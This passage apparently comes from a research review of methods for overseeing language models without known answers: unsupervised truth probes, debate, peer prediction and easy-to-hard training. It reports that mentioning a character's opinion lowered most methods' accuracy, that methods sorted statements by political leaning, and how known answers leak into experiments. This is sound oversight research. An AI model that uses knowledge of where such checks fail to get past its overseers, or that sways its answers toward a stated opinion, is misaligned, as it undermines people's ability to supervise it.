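Canavan and colleagues ran several tests, including the one with political statements, in which such methods could pick up something other than truth. They tested probes trained without labels and a variant of the method above that needs less compute. In this variant, a model repeatedly labels examples and uses those labels to guide the next round. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as those from the original method.

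In one test, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Mentioning the character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Nearly every method sorted the PolitiFact statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about facts.

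In another test, which measured uncertainty directly, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none was much less confident about the opinions. A system that abstained below a certain confidence would therefore have withheld many correct answers and still judged opinions true or false. Combining several probes, or adding labels from easy questions, helped in some tests but not reliably.

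### Hidden answers and unknown ones

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers knew the answers but did not use them in training. The table compares what the supervisor lacked in each case.

| Method and task | What the supervisor lacked | Did a model train on the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction, exam questions | The answer key | Yes |
| Debate, questions about stories | The story | No |
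| Debate, new technologies | Expertise | No |
| Debate, competition maths | The answer key and some skill | Yes |
| Easy-to-hard, commands and politics | Labels for the hard task | Only a probe |
| Label-free, maths and misconceptions | The answer key | Yes |
| Label-free, author's gender | The ability to judge (people got 60% right) | Yes |

Identifying an author's gender is the only task here on which people were shown to judge badly and a model trained without their help did better. In the two debate studies with human judges, the judges also couldn't check the answers themselves, but nobody trained a model on their verdicts. Training on debates did improve answers to maths problems, but the judge was another language model and the researchers could look up the correct answers.

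Benchmark questions with hidden answers differ from questions nobody can answer, because someone has already worked out the answers and pretraining text often contains them or something similar. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their public benchmarks, though they say it can't apply to the data for the Claude assistant. Models are more likely to share errors on questions where experts are wrong or the evidence is misleading. Methods that rely on agreement between answers would do worst on those questions, but these benchmarks contain few of them.

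Known answers can also influence an experiment through researchers' choices. Canavan and colleagues chose which layer to probe based on its performance on labelled maths problems, and Kenton and colleagues needed correct answers to find each run's peak. Hiding the labels completely would probably have favoured debate even more in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, because the run without a critic lost accuracy if it continued past its peak. In peer prediction, the choice of scoring model could determine whether right or wrong answers were rewarded more.

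Questions about future events would be a closer substitute for questions beyond human knowledge. Nobody knows the answers when the method is designed or the model is trained, but researchers could measure accuracy once the outcomes are known.
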